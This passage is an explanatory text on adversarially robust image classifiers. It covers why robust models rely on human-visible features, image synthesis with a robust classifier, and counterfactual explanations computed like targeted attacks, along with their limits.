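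An attack changes each feature according to the weight the trained model gives it. It changes all 10,000 weak features slightly on the ordinary model, which a person would see as faint noise, while on the robust model it can change only the strong feature. Deep networks are not linear, so this is only an analogy, but it agrees with the evidence that adversarially trained networks rely more on features that people can see.

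The noise computed from an ordinary model contains information that a network can use, though people can't interpret it. The network in Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment learned to recognise normal pictures from it.

### Making pictures with a classifier

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used this effect to generate and edit images without training a separate generator. They started from a blurry random image with roughly the colours and layout typical of a class, then used PGD to raise the robust classifier's score for that class. They used similar methods to fill in missing parts of photos, sharpen small images and turn horses into zebras.

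On ImageNet, pictures made by raising a robust classifier's confidence had an Inception score of 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, a leading generator of the time. On CIFAR-10, they scored 7.5 and BigGAN scored 9.2. The Inception score is higher when a separate classifier labels the pictures confidently and the labels vary. This probably favours pictures made by raising a classifier's confidence, so the ImageNet result is weak evidence that they looked more realistic than BigGAN's. The experiment more convincingly shows how much a robust classifier learns about what objects look like.

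### Asking what would change the answer

The same method can help to explain a classifier's decision. A counterfactual explanation shows how an input would have to change for the model to give a different answer. For an image x and another class t, one can look for

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, t)$$

This is the same procedure as a targeted attack. The result is useful as an explanation only if a person can see what changed and relate it to the class. If the steps from "car" to "ship" mostly turn the road into water, the model may be relying on backgrounds, which its developers can test with photos of ships in dry dock.

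The main objection is that the explanation applies only to the robust model. Many systems in use are ordinary classifiers, for which the same steps produce unreadable noise. A company could train a robust version to get clearer pictures, but that version may rely on different features, so its pictures could hide the weakness the company is looking for. Even on a robust model, a counterfactual shows a change that is enough to alter the answer, which may not be the reason for the original answer. Drooping ears might change the label from "cat" to "dog", for example, even though the model had recognised the cat mainly by its eyes.
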